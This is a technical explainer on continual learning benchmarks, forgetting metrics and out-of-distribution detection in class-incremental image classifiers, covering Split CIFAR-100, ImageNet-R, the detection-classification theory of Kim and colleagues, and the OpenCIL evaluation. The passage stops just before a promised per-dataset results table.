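# Measuring out-of-distribution robustness in continual learning benchmarks

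## Class-incremental benchmarks and two kinds of unfamiliar input

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. Neural networks do this poorly by default because training on a new task overwrites weights that earlier tasks depended on. Performance on those earlier tasks then collapses, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Most continual learning benchmarks use image classification and measure how well a model still classifies held-out images of the classes it has learned. The usual scores do not directly measure out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns images of things the model never learned and images of familiar classes under unfamiliar conditions.

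### The class-incremental setting

Suppose a model learns to tell cats from dogs first, and cows from horses later. In task-incremental learning, every test image comes with a label for its task, so the model only has to choose between the two animals in that task. In class-incremental learning, test images have no task label, so the model must choose among all four animals. It therefore has to tell cats from cows, although the two never appeared together in training. This example comes from *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022). The paper also describes domain-incremental learning, where the classes stay the same but the conditions change, as when a system learns to drive in one kind of weather after another.

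*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) splits the class-incremental problem into predicting the class within a task and inferring which task an input belongs to. Inferring the task resembles rejecting unfamiliar inputs, because what the model learned from cats and dogs should respond more weakly to a cow than what it learned from cows and horses.

Designers of class-incremental benchmarks usually use an existing image dataset. They divide its classes into non-overlapping groups, called tasks, and train the model on one task after another. The point just after the model finishes a task is called a step. At each step, they test the model on held-out images from every class it has been trained on so far.

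Split CIFAR-100 divides CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, into a sequence of tasks. The dataset has 100 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test images. Van de Ven and colleagues randomly assigned the classes to ten tasks of ten, with a new assignment for each run. The benchmark is still widely used. For example, *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) runs it with 5, 10 or 20 classes per task. Another protocol starts with half the classes. In *Merge and Bound* (2025), the model first learns 50 classes together, then the other 50 over 5, 10, 25 or 50 steps, with the longest sequence adding one class per step. Some papers include the protocol in the benchmark's name. In *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), CIFAR-100-B0-10 means ten tasks of ten classes, and CIFAR-100-B50-10 means 50 classes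 followed by five tasks of ten.

These choices change the results a good deal. *REDAR* (2026) reports average accuracy on CIFAR-100 when a model learns half the classes first and the rest in later steps. For iCaRL, an older method that stores example images, average accuracy drops from 60.32% with two later steps to 45.40% with ten.

### What "Split ImageNet" can mean

"Split ImageNet" can refer to different datasets in different papers. The full version, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes. *OpenCIL* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test whether class-incremental models can reject unfamiliar images. ImageNet-100 keeps 100 of the classes, and *Hierarchical Dual-Subspace Decoupling for Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses one version of it. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and smaller images. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental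 Learning* (2026) uses it instead of ImageNet-1K because having fewer training images made a larger set of experiments feasible. Mini-ImageNet is common in few-shot work, where later classes have only a few training images, as in *Few Shot Class Incremental Learning via Efficient Prototype Replay and Calibration*.

Unlike the other benchmarks, ImageNet-R represents its 200 ImageNet classes with cartoons, graffiti, origami and other renditions instead of ordinary photographs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned it into a continual learning benchmark in *DualPrompt*. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) recommends it for evaluating robustness, although models in this benchmark both train and are tested on renditions.

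| Dataset | Classes | Training / test images | Image size | Typical splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 1.28 million / 50,000 | varies | 50, 100 or 200 classes per task; or half first |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 100,000 / 30,000 in one version | varies | ten tasks of ten; or 50 classes first |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 64 × 64 | ten tasks of twenty; or 100 classes first |
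| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 84 × 84 | 60 classes first, then five at a time with five training images each |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 24,000 / 6,000 | varies | ten tasks of twenty |

A single row of this table can cover several benchmarks. For example, two papers that both report "ImageNet-100" accuracy may have used different test images. The version above has 300 test images per class, but the usual ImageNet-1K test set has only 50, so most of the 300 must come from elsewhere.

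Many recent methods start from a model pretrained on a large image collection, and Wang and colleagues point out that such collections usually include ImageNet. The model may therefore have already trained on classes that are supposed to be new in the benchmark. This was one of their reasons for preferring ImageNet-R.

### The accuracy matrix

Researchers record the results of a class-incremental run in a matrix. Each row is a step, each column is a task, and each entry is the accuracy on that task's test images at that step. Here is an invented run with three tasks of equal size, in percent:

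| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | | | 90 |
| After task 2 | 70 | 85 | | 77.5 |
| After task 3 | 60 | 65 | 85 | 70 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (60 + 65 + 85) / 3 = 70. Average incremental accuracy is the mean of the step averages in the right-hand column, (90 + 77.5 + 70) / 3 = 79.2. It includes accuracy at earlier steps, and is usually higher than final average accuracy because those steps involve fewer classes.

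Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, introduced the standard measure of forgetting. For each earlier task, they subtract the current accuracy from the best accuracy the model reached on that task at any previous step. For example, if task 1 has fallen from a best of 90% to 60% and task 2 from 85% to 65%, they have lost 30 and 20 points, so average forgetting is 25 points. Task 3, the latest, is excluded because no training has followed it. They use the best accuracy rather than the first because later training can improve a task before harming it. In their example, a task's accuracy runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four steps, so their measure gives a loss of 0.3, while comparing with the first value would give only 0.2.

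Papers use different names for these two averages. *Hierarchical Dual-Subspace Decoupling for Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models* reports them as "Last" and "Avg", while Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, abbreviate them as ACA and AIA. The two averages can differ widely. On Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, Gupta and colleagues measured a final average accuracy of 45.20% and an average incremental accuracy of 62.02% for BiC, a replay method that also corrects a bias towards recent classes.

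Average accuracy is also ambiguous when tasks differ in size. Suppose a model learns 50 classes in the first task and ten in each of five later tasks, and its final accuracy is 40% on the first task and 80% on each of the others. Its average accuracy is then 73.3% over tasks but 60% over classes.

Forgetting scores also need to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that learns little has little to forget. On Split ImageNet-R, Wang and colleagues trained only a final classification layer on a frozen pretrained model. Forgetting was just 7.57 points, but accuracy was only 27.01%. A replay method with 5,000 stored images had 23.31 points of forgetting but reached 65.18% accuracy. Chaudhry and colleagues call the failure to learn new tasks intransigence and measure it as the accuracy gap on the newest task between the incremental model and a model trained on all the data.

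### Families of method

Replay methods store some images from earlier tasks and mix them into later training. Distillation methods penalise the new model when its outputs differ from the previous model's. Weight penalties discourage changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Expansion methods add new parts to the network for new tasks and protect the old parts. Prompt methods freeze a pretrained model and train small sets of extra input vectors, called prompts, that adapt it to each task.

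The table below gives final average accuracy from two comparisons on Split CIFAR-100, with ten tasks of ten classes each. The last row is the joint-training reference, a model trained on all classes together, which shows the accuracy possible without forgetting.

| Method | van de Ven and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 7.71 | 33.61 |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 8.24 | 47.01 |
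| Distillation (LwF) | 25.57 | 60.69 |
| Replay (ER) | 37.57 | 82.53 |
| Prompts (DualPrompt) | – | 86.51 |
| Joint training | 49.78 | 90.85 |

A model that recognised only the last ten classes could score at most 10%, and plain training and the weight penalty both score roughly that in the left-hand column. The weight penalty does much better in an easier setting, reaching 76.34% when van de Ven and colleagues supplied the task label.

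The two columns differ mainly because of the starting model. Van de Ven and colleagues used a small network with lower layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, a related dataset of ten other classes. Wang and colleagues used a much larger vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet. An accuracy of 50% would be excellent in the left column and poor in the right, so a score on this benchmark means little without the joint-training reference for the same network.

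### Rejecting unknown classes and recognising shifted ones

Papers use "out-of-distribution" for two kinds of input that call for opposite responses. An unknown-class input belongs to a class the model has not learned, such as a car shown to an animal classifier, and the model should reject it. A shifted input belongs to a learned class but appears under changed conditions, such as noise, a drawing style, a new viewpoint or a later date. The model should classify it as usual, so a blurry dog should still be labeled "dog". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that learn all their classes at once, describes the first kind as semantic shift and the second as covariate shift.

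In continual learning, the set of unknown classes also changes as the model learns new tasks. To a model that has learned only cats and dogs, a cow is an unknown-class input, but it becomes in-distribution once the model learns cows in the next task. A car remains unknown unless a later task includes cars.

A model can do well at one of these jobs and badly at the other because classification depends on which class gets the highest output for an image, while rejection depends on how that output compares with the outputs for other images. For example, a model that responds weakly to anything unlike its training photographs rejects cars, but it also rejects a pencil sketch of a dog, even if "dog" was its best guess. A model that responds strongly to any four-legged outline classifies dogs correctly in fog, in sketches and in poor light, but it also confidently accepts a fox as a dog.

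### Scores and thresholds

A classifier produces one raw output per class, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one, by dividing exp(z) for each class by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. To decide whether to reject an image, researchers reduce these outputs to a single "known" score, which should be high for learned classes and low for everything else. Three versions are common:

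- Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the top class.
- Maximum logit is the largest logit, without the softmax.
- The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of exp(z) over all classes. Energy itself is the negative of this quantity, so a known image should have low energy.

If one image has logits 5, 1 and 0 and another has logits 2, −2 and −3, both get the same predicted class and the same maximum softmax probability, about 0.976, because the second set is the first with 3 subtracted from every entry. Their maximum logits are 5 and 2, and their energy scores are about 5.02 and 2.02. A threshold of 4 on either the maximum logit or the energy score would accept the first image and reject the second, but no threshold on the maximum softmax probability could separate them. Classification accuracy would be the same whichever score was used.

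The system accepts an image if its score reaches the threshold and rejects it otherwise. Some papers, including *OpenOOD v1.5*, instead use a score that measures how unfamiliar an image is, so the system rejects images that score above the threshold.

### Detection metrics

Ten invented images are enough to show how the metrics work. Five belong to known classes and five to unknown ones, in descending order of "known" score:

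| Score | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | known | known | unknown | known | known | unknown | known | unknown | unknown | unknown |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one. Here the known image scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 84%. Chance is 50%. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it uses only the order of the scores and needs no threshold, but an operator can't work out where to set a threshold from a high AUROC alone.

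FPR95 is the share of unknown images that the system accepts when the threshold is low enough to accept 95% of known images, so a lower value is better. With only five known images, the system must accept all of them to reach 95%, which requires lowering the threshold to 0.65. Two of the five unknown images, with scores of 0.93 and 0.71, are then also accepted, so FPR95 is 40%.

Miao and colleagues define FPR95 this way. Zhang and colleagues treat unknown images as the positive class. Under that convention, FPR95 read literally would be the share of known images that the system wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. In the example, catching all five unknown images means rejecting everything up to 0.93, which includes three of the five known images, or 60%. A reader comparing FPR95 across papers therefore needs to check which class counts as positive.

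Average precision, or the area under the precision-recall curve, has the same problem. Miao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues count unknown images as positive. To calculate it their way, one goes through the images from the lowest score to the highest and, at each unknown image, records the share of images so far that are unknown. In the example these shares are 100%, 100%, 100%, 80% and 62.5%, so the average precision is their mean, 88.5%. If known images were positive and one started from the highest score, it would be 85.3%. Unlike AUROC, average precision also depends on the proportion of unknown images in the test.

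### Near and far unknowns

A detector's score depends heavily on which unknown images it faces. Near unknowns resemble the known classes in content, and far unknowns do not. For a model of CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet as near, because both consist of pictures of particular objects. Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes count as far. (Tiny-ImageNet thus supplies the known classes in some studies and the unknown ones in others.)

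The distinction between near and far unknowns is loose. ImageNet-1K is so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort its unknowns by content, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors performed. *OpenCIL* labels two of their far datasets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, as near. Near unknowns are also not always harder to detect. Using maximum softmax probability, Zhang and colleagues measured a lower AUROC for near unknowns than for far ones on ImageNet-1K (76.02% versus 85.23%), as expected, but a higher one on CIFAR-100 (80.27% versus 77.76%).

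Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that combined both kinds of unfamiliar input. They added shifted images to the known side of ImageNet-1K, including corrupted photographs and the renditions of ImageNet-R, and left the unknown side unchanged. AUROC for near unknowns, again with maximum softmax probability, fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. Most other detectors also lost more than 10%. The detectors probably did worse because they gave low scores to shifted images of known classes, like the imaginary model that rejects a sketch of a dog.

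Training that helps a model classify shifted inputs does not reliably help it reject unknown ones, and the effect can depend on the detection score. PixMix, a method that blends fractals into the training images, raised classification accuracy on the combined set of ordinary and shifted images from 54.35% to 57.27%. But it lowered AUROC for detecting far unknowns from 83.49% to 70.00% when Zhang and colleagues used GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients. When they used maximum softmax probability on the same models and test images, PixMix raised AUROC slightly, from 72.32% to 73.47%.

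## Whether classification accuracy already measures robustness

If a high class-incremental score guaranteed good rejection, a separate test of rejection would be unnecessary. There is a serious argument that it does, based on the similarity between inferring an image's task and rejecting unfamiliar images. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022) formalized this idea in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* and concluded that good out-of-distribution detection and good classification within each task are together necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) restated the result more narrowly in *Open-World Continual Learning*, and under that version classification accuracy leaves much of robustness unmeasured.

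### Splitting the class probability

Suppose again that a model learns cats and dogs in task 1 and cows and horses in task 2. The probability it gives to "cow" is a product of two others:

P(cow | image) = P(cow | image, task 2) × P(task 2 | image)

The first factor is within-task prediction, the choice between cow and horse once the task is fixed. Task-incremental benchmarks measure only this factor. The second is task-id prediction, the choice between the two tasks. The formula requires that no class belongs to two tasks and that classes do not overlap. It applies even to a network with no separate component for choosing a task, because the network's probabilities for cow and horse add up to P(task 2 | image).

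Cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss splits in two:

total loss = within-task loss + task-id loss

If the two factors for a cow are 0.9 and 0.8, the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.72. The total loss is 0.33, of which 0.11 comes from the choice between cow and horse and 0.22 from the choice of task. Kim and colleagues state this theorem as an upper bound, but their proof shows that the two sides are equal. Neither part of the loss can be negative, so a model with a low total loss must be good at both choices.

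### Detection among the learned tasks

The next step connects task-id prediction to detection by giving each task its own detector, which outputs the probability p that an image belongs to that task. These probabilities need not add up to one, since several detectors or none may accept the same image. A detector's loss is −log(p) for an image from its own task and −log(1 − p) for any other image.

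A good task predictor can be turned into good detectors by using P(task k | image) as the output of detector k. The loss of the correct task's detector then equals the task-id loss. The loss of a wrong task's detector is no larger, because a wrong task's probability is at most one minus the correct task's probability.

Good detectors also supply a good task predictor, if one divides each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs. Suppose detector k has a loss of at most δₖ, and c is the correct task. Then:

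task-id loss ≤ exp(δ_c) × Σₖ (1 − exp(−δₖ))

The right-hand side goes to zero as the detectors' losses do, but it adds up errors over all tasks. Suppose every detector outputs 0.9 for images from its own task and 0.1 for all others. With two tasks, the correct task gets a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. With ten tasks, it gets only 0.9 / (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.5, although each detector is as good as before.

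Together, these results explain why detection is called "necessary and sufficient". It is sufficient because low detector losses and a low within-task loss guarantee a low total loss. It is necessary because any classifier with a low total loss already contains good detectors, which can be obtained by summing its class probabilities within each task. By this argument, measuring how well a class-incremental model classifies also measures how well it detects.

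One weakness is that the theorems concern loss, while benchmarks report accuracy. Suppose the correct label is "cow", and a model gives 0.51 to "cow" and 0.49 to "cat". The benchmark counts this as correct, but the loss is 0.67 and the model barely distinguishes the two tasks.

### Classes outside every task

A larger problem is that every image in these theorems belongs to a learned task. The detector for cats and dogs has to reject cows and horses, but it is never shown a car. Kim and colleagues call this closed-world detection, where one task's classes count as known and the other learned tasks' classes as unknown. Open-world detection also covers classes outside every task. It implies closed-world detection, but the reverse is not true. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary class-incremental learning requires only closed-world detection. The 2022 version of the claim lacks this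 qualifier, so a reader can easily take it to cover unknown classes in general.

In *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), from the same group, study whether class-incremental learning is possible in principle. They note that a model may produce an output for an image from a task it has not learned yet, but they "regard it as non-sense" until the model has learned that task. This convention is reasonable in a proof, but a deployed classifier will still label the image, and someone may act on the label.

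Two hypothetical models show how much a benchmark can miss. Both have learned to classify the four animals. Model B is identical to model A, except that it spreads its probabilities more evenly over the four classes when a photograph contains wheels. The table gives each model's top class and the probability the model assigns to that class.

| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat, 0.95 | cat, 0.95 |
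| Dog | dog, 0.80 | dog, 0.80 |
| Cow | cow, 0.90 | cow, 0.90 |
| Horse | horse, 0.85 | horse, 0.85 |
| Car | horse, 0.97 | horse, 0.40 |
| Bicycle | cow, 0.88 | cow, 0.35 |

The two models have the same accuracy, forgetting and loss on the animals, and the closed-world detectors derived from them are identical. But with maximum softmax probability as the "known" score and a threshold of 0.8, model A accepts the car and the bicycle, while model B rejects both. AUROC is 25% for model A and 100% for model B. More test images of animals would not help tell the models apart if none of the images contained wheels.

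Closed-world and open-world detection can call for different scores. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that ordinary detectors are a poor choice for task-id prediction. An ordinary detector has to guard against every other class in the world without data on them, whereas a class-incremental learner only has to distinguish one task from the other learned tasks, and may have stored images from those. Lin and colleagues therefore divide an input's probability density under one task by its density under all the others. They prove that this likelihood ratio gives the highest possible AUROC for separating that task's inputs from the other tasks' inputs.

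They illustrate the point with an example in which each input is a single number instead of an image. Inputs from task t follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and inputs from the other tasks follow one with mean 0 and variance 0.01. An input of 0 lies at the centre of task t, so a detector that uses only the density of task t gives it the highest score. Yet its density is ten times higher under the other tasks than under task t. An input of 1 is less typical of task t but almost impossible under the others, so the ratio correctly favours task t.

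In the same example, the ratio for an input x is 0.1 × exp(49.5x²), which grows without limit as x moves away from zero. An input of 10 is practically impossible under either distribution, so it probably comes from something else. Using the ratio would still assign it to task t with near certainty, while the simpler detector would reject it. The best possible score for separating learned tasks can therefore be a very poor one for rejecting everything else. The example does not show that Lin and colleagues' complete method accepts unknown classes, because that method also uses the model's logits.

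### Extending the theory to the open world

Kim and colleagues extend their theory by adding an imaginary task with a single class, "none of the learned classes". An image belongs there if every detector rejects it. Let S be the sum of the detectors' outputs, and let R be the product of one minus each output. Then:

P(none of the learned classes | image) = R / (S + R)

Each learned task gets its own detector's output divided by S + R, so all the probabilities add up to one.

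Suppose a car reaches a system with two detectors, and each outputs 0.1. Then S is 0.2 and R is 0.81, so the system gives the car an 80% probability of belonging to no learned class. If one detector instead outputs 0.9, the probability falls to 8%, so a single bad detector is enough to make the result wrong. Long task sequences are also a problem. With ten detectors that each output 0.1, the probability is only 26%, even though each output strongly favours rejection.

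With this extra class, Kim and colleagues derive a new form of the earlier theorems. Good within-task prediction and good open-world detection are necessary and sufficient for a low loss on the combined problem of classifying learned classes and rejecting all others.

The result is correct, but it doesn't let us infer from an ordinary benchmark score how well a system handles unknown classes. It implies that the whole system rejects cars only if we assume that each detector already has a low loss on cars. The "necessary" half starts from a low loss on the combined problem, which includes inputs from unknown classes. A standard benchmark has no such inputs, so it cannot measure that loss. A detector that rejects handwritten digits may also still accept a fox, and the theory does not specify which unknown classes to use.

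### Class-incremental learners built from detectors

The theory has been more useful for designing methods. Kim and colleagues first tested whether better closed-world detection goes with better accuracy. They applied ODIN to 13 trained class-incremental methods. ODIN is a detection technique that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input image. For each task, they used AUROC to measure how well the model's outputs for that task separated that task's images from those of the other tasks, then averaged the values.

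On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, AUROC and final average accuracy moved in the same direction for 12 of the 13 methods, rising for six and falling for six. For DER++, a replay method, AUROC rose from 85.99% to 88.21% and accuracy from 53.71% to 55.29%. The relationship was weaker on CIFAR-10 with five tasks, where the two measures moved in opposite directions for four methods. The most extreme case was HAL, another replay method, whose AUROC fell from 86.16% to 76.27% while its accuracy rose from 32.82% to 44.75%.

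Such exceptions arise partly because AUROC is computed separately for each detector, whereas classification compares scores across detectors. Suppose detector 1 gives a score of 5 to images from its own task and 4 to all others, while detector 2 gives 3 to images from its own task and 1 to all others. Both have an AUROC of 100%. But an image from task 2 scores 4 on detector 1 and 3 on detector 2, so the system wrongly assigns it to task 1. Kim and colleagues correct for such differences in scale by adjusting each task's outputs with a small set of stored images. AUROC is therefore an imperfect guide to accuracy even when all classes are known.

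Kim and colleagues also built new methods by combining existing ones. In one, they replaced the usual training of HAT with CSI. HAT reserves parts of a network for each task, which largely prevents forgetting when the task label is available. CSI is a detection method that learns to tell images apart from rotated copies of themselves. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the change raised closed-world AUROC from 77.7% to 84.5% and final average accuracy from 41.1% to 63.3%.

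Better detection explains only part of that gain, because CSI also raised accuracy with the task label supplied, from 84.0% to 92.0%. Dividing accuracy without the label by accuracy with it separates the two effects. Of the images that HAT classified correctly with the label, it classified 49% correctly without it. With CSI, this share was 69%. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the right task, as the theory predicts.

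Other methods use stored images from earlier tasks as examples of what to reject. In MORE, which Kim and colleagues introduce in the same paper, each task's classifier has an extra class for these images. ROW, from Kim and colleagues' work on learnability, computes separate outputs for classification and detection from the same features. MORE had the highest average AUROC in its designers' tests on classes from tasks it had not yet learned, so training a model to reject images from learned tasks may also help it reject some unknown classes. However, the compared methods rank differently on accuracy and rejection, so accuracy does not reliably predict rejection.

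*Geometry-driven OOD Detectors Are Class-Incremental Learners* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, CVPR 2026) takes the idea of detectors as classifiers further. Its method adds small trainable modules to a frozen vision transformer. Each task gets a fixed set of target directions, one per class, spaced as far apart as possible. With 20 classes, the cosine of the angle between any two directions is −1/19. Training pulls the features of each class into a tight cluster around its direction. At test time, the score for a class is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the class's direction.

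Jia and colleagues reason that an image from another task should lie far from all of a task's directions. To check this, they trained models on two successive tasks and compared the top score from the correct task's model with the top score from the wrong task's model. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, and ImageNet-R, their method chose the wrong task less often than two conventional classifiers, and the gaps between scores were larger.

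The method, called GOD, also achieved higher accuracy than earlier ones, with a final average accuracy of 66.80% on Stanford Cars with ten tasks, compared with 61.82% for the best earlier method in the comparison. This supports the closed-world link between detection and classification. The paper describes each task's classifier as able to reject unfamiliar inputs, meaning inputs that belong to another learned task. But the system picks the highest score across all tasks, so every image receives a label. Neither evaluation metric, average incremental accuracy or final average accuracy, involves an unknown class, and tight clusters for known car models don't determine where the features of an unknown object, such as a motorcycle, would fall.

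### What Split ImageNet-R measures

If the test images differed enough from the training images, accuracy on known classes could still be evidence of the other kind of robustness, the ability to recognise those classes under changed conditions. Some papers present Split ImageNet-R as such a test. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse*, for example, cites the severe shift from natural photographs to artistic renditions.

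That shift lies between the pretraining data and the benchmark, not between the benchmark's own training and test sets. Wang and colleagues did not reserve any style for testing, so a model can learn "dog" from cartoons and origami and then be tested on more dogs in the same styles. By the definitions used here, those test images are in-distribution. The same images count as shifted inputs in *OpenOOD v1.5* because its models learn the classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

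Split ImageNet-R does test how well a pretrained model handles a dataset far from its pretraining data. SimpleCIL, a baseline that never changes the pretrained network, is one way to gauge that distance. It averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a test image to the class with the most similar average. Learning a new class does not change the old averages, so the order of the tasks does not matter. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, SimpleCIL had the same final accuracy with five tasks as with ten on every dataset. A low score is therefore due to features that suit the dataset poorly rather than to forgetting.

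The table gives their final average accuracy with ten tasks. ImageNet-A consists of natural images chosen because they are hard for standard models.

| Dataset | SimpleCIL (frozen network) | Best earlier method | GOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.21 | 87.25 | 88.11 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.35 | 77.58 | 79.20 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.24 | 58.76 | 59.38 |
| Stanford Cars | 38.26 | 61.82 | 66.80 |

The frozen network, SimpleCIL, scores about 15 points lower on ImageNet-R than on CIFAR-100. Adapting the network with GOD adds 17.85 points on ImageNet-R and 11.90 on CIFAR-100. This fits the view that ImageNet-R is further from the pretraining data and that methods that can adapt have more to gain there. But SimpleCIL's score is only a rough measure of distance, since it also depends on how many classes there are and how alike they look. The score is lowest on Stanford Cars, which contains ordinary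 photographs of cars that are hard to tell apart.

Jia and colleagues conclude that their method helps most where the pretrained features are insufficient. Its lead over the best earlier method grows from 0.86 points on CIFAR-100 to 1.62 on ImageNet-R and 4.98 on Stanford Cars, which fits this conclusion. But on ImageNet-A the lead is only 0.62 points, even though the frozen network does worse there than on ImageNet-R.

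Joint training gives further evidence that forgetting is not the only cause of low accuracy on ImageNet-R. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on all the ImageNet-R classes and rendition styles at once, its accuracy was 79.13%, almost 12 points lower than with joint training on CIFAR-100.

Wang and colleagues also expected the variety within each class to make small stores of replay images less effective, but their results do not clearly show this. When they reduced the store from 5,000 images to 1,000, the accuracy of a standard replay method fell by 10.05 points on ImageNet-R and by 14.66 points on CIFAR-100.

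A method can score well on Split ImageNet-R by learning from the cartoons and origami in its training set, without getting better at recognising a style it has never seen. A benchmark would have to keep at least one style out of training to test recognition of unseen styles.

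## Testing rejection with outside datasets

The easiest source of unknown-class inputs is another dataset. For example, after training a model on CIFAR-100, researchers can mix pictures of handwritten digits into the test images and measure how well the "known" score separates the two. Unlike classes taken from later tasks, the digits remain unknown no matter how many tasks the model learns.

OpenCIL applies this procedure to many combinations of learner and detector. The design and results described here come from the preprint, which appeared two years before Miao and colleagues published the paper in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in March 2026.

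### How OpenCIL works

Miao and colleagues trained four class-incremental learners (iCaRL, BiC, WA and FOSTER) on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. WA rescales the classifier's weights so that new classes do not dominate, and FOSTER expands the network for each task and then compresses it. The learners could store 2,000 images from CIFAR-100 or 20,000 from ImageNet-1K. The main experiments divided each dataset into ten equal tasks.

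Miao and colleagues pair each learner with 15 existing detectors. Nine calculate a score from the trained model's outputs or features. The other six need their own training, which could make the model forget more, so the researchers freeze the model and train a second classifier on its features, using the current task's images and the stored ones. The original classifier still chooses the label, and the second supplies only the "known" score. Training on the next task then continues from the original model.

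A learner therefore has the same accuracy with every detector, which makes the detectors easy to compare. But the design cannot measure how well a model would do if it learned to reject unknowns while learning its classes, as MORE does.

There are six outside datasets for each benchmark. At step t of T, the test uses only part of each one:

unknown images at step t = full number × t/T

After three of ten tasks, for instance, the test set has 3,000 known images from CIFAR-100 and 3,000 unknown images from the 10,000 handwritten digits in MNIST. Without this matching, unknown images would outnumber known ones by ten to one after the first task and equal them after the last. The changing ratio would distort average precision but not AUROC or FPR95. For those two metrics, matching only makes the early estimates noisier because it uses fewer unknown images.

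### Accuracy and rejection compared

The table gives average incremental accuracy, AUROC and FPR95, all as percentages. AUROC and FPR95 are averaged over all steps, the six outside datasets and 16 detectors, including a new one that Miao and colleagues designed.

| Learner | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | ImageNet-1K accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 60.08 | 70.33 | 83.85 | 44.44 | 65.94 | 90.31 |
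| BiC | 61.68 | 69.18 | 81.92 | 49.63 | 69.41 | 88.78 |
| WA | 65.88 | 72.86 | 81.48 | 52.22 | 67.04 | 90.38 |
| FOSTER | 66.01 | 74.74 | 78.18 | 52.29 | 68.90 | 89.50 |

On CIFAR-100, FOSTER is best at both classification and rejection. On ImageNet-1K, WA classifies better than BiC but is worse at rejecting unknowns, with a lower AUROC for all 16 detectors. The same pattern holds on average when Miao and colleagues use tasks of 50 or 200 classes instead of 100.

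The choice of detector affects AUROC at least as much as the choice of learner. For iCaRL on CIFAR-100, AUROC ranges from 64.40% to 74.17% depending on the detector. ReAct, a detector that clips unusually large activations, reaches 74.87% with WA on CIFAR-100 but only 55.66% with iCaRL on ImageNet-1K, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

A detector with an FPR95 of 80 to 90% would be a poor safeguard. Suppose a system with an FPR95 of 85% receives 900 images of taught classes and 100 of unknown objects. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, it rejects 45 known images and 15 unknown ones. Three out of four rejections are mistakes, and the system labels the other 85 unknown images as taught classes. A detector that rejected 5% of all images at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the ImageNet-1K results are only slightly better than random rejection. An operator could raise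 the threshold to catch more unknown images, but the system would then reject more known images too.

### Old classes, new classes and energy regularisation

Miao and colleagues trace the errors to two biases. First, the models have low confidence on images from old classes, often lower than on images of unknown objects. A threshold low enough to accept the old classes therefore also accepts many unknown images. Second, the models are more confident when they assign an unknown image to a recently learned class than to an old one.

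Unequal training data probably explains much of both biases. By the last CIFAR-100 task, the 90 old classes share 2,000 stored images, or about 22 each, while each new class has 500.

Their new detector, bi-directional energy regularisation (BER), trains the second classifier to counter both biases. For the new classes, it blends pairs of images from different classes and treats the blends as unknowns, which should have a lower "known" score than real images. For the old classes, it mixes a trace of a new image into each stored image and trains the classifier to give the result a high "known" score. It does not make artificial unknowns from stored images because those images tend to be typical of their classes, and treating blends of them as unknown would shrink the range of old-class images the classifier accepts.

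BER's stated mixing weight for old classes is 0.002, so the blend is 99.8% old image and adds little variety. Any benefit probably comes mainly from the extra training on stored images. Anyone reimplementing BER will also find that the preprint's formula for new classes pushes the energies in the opposite direction to the one described, apparently because of a sign error.

BER raises iCaRL's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 70.35% to 74.17% and lowers FPR95 from 83.74% to 78.87%, compared with the plain energy score. Its AUROC gain over the best existing detector is much smaller, ranging from 0.08 to 0.94 points across the four learners and two datasets. Even BER's best average FPR95, with FOSTER on CIFAR-100, is 74.58%, so it still accepts about three-quarters of unknown images as known.

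### Choosing near and far datasets

An average over six datasets can hide large differences between them. These are the results for iCaRL on CIFAR-100 with the plain energy score:

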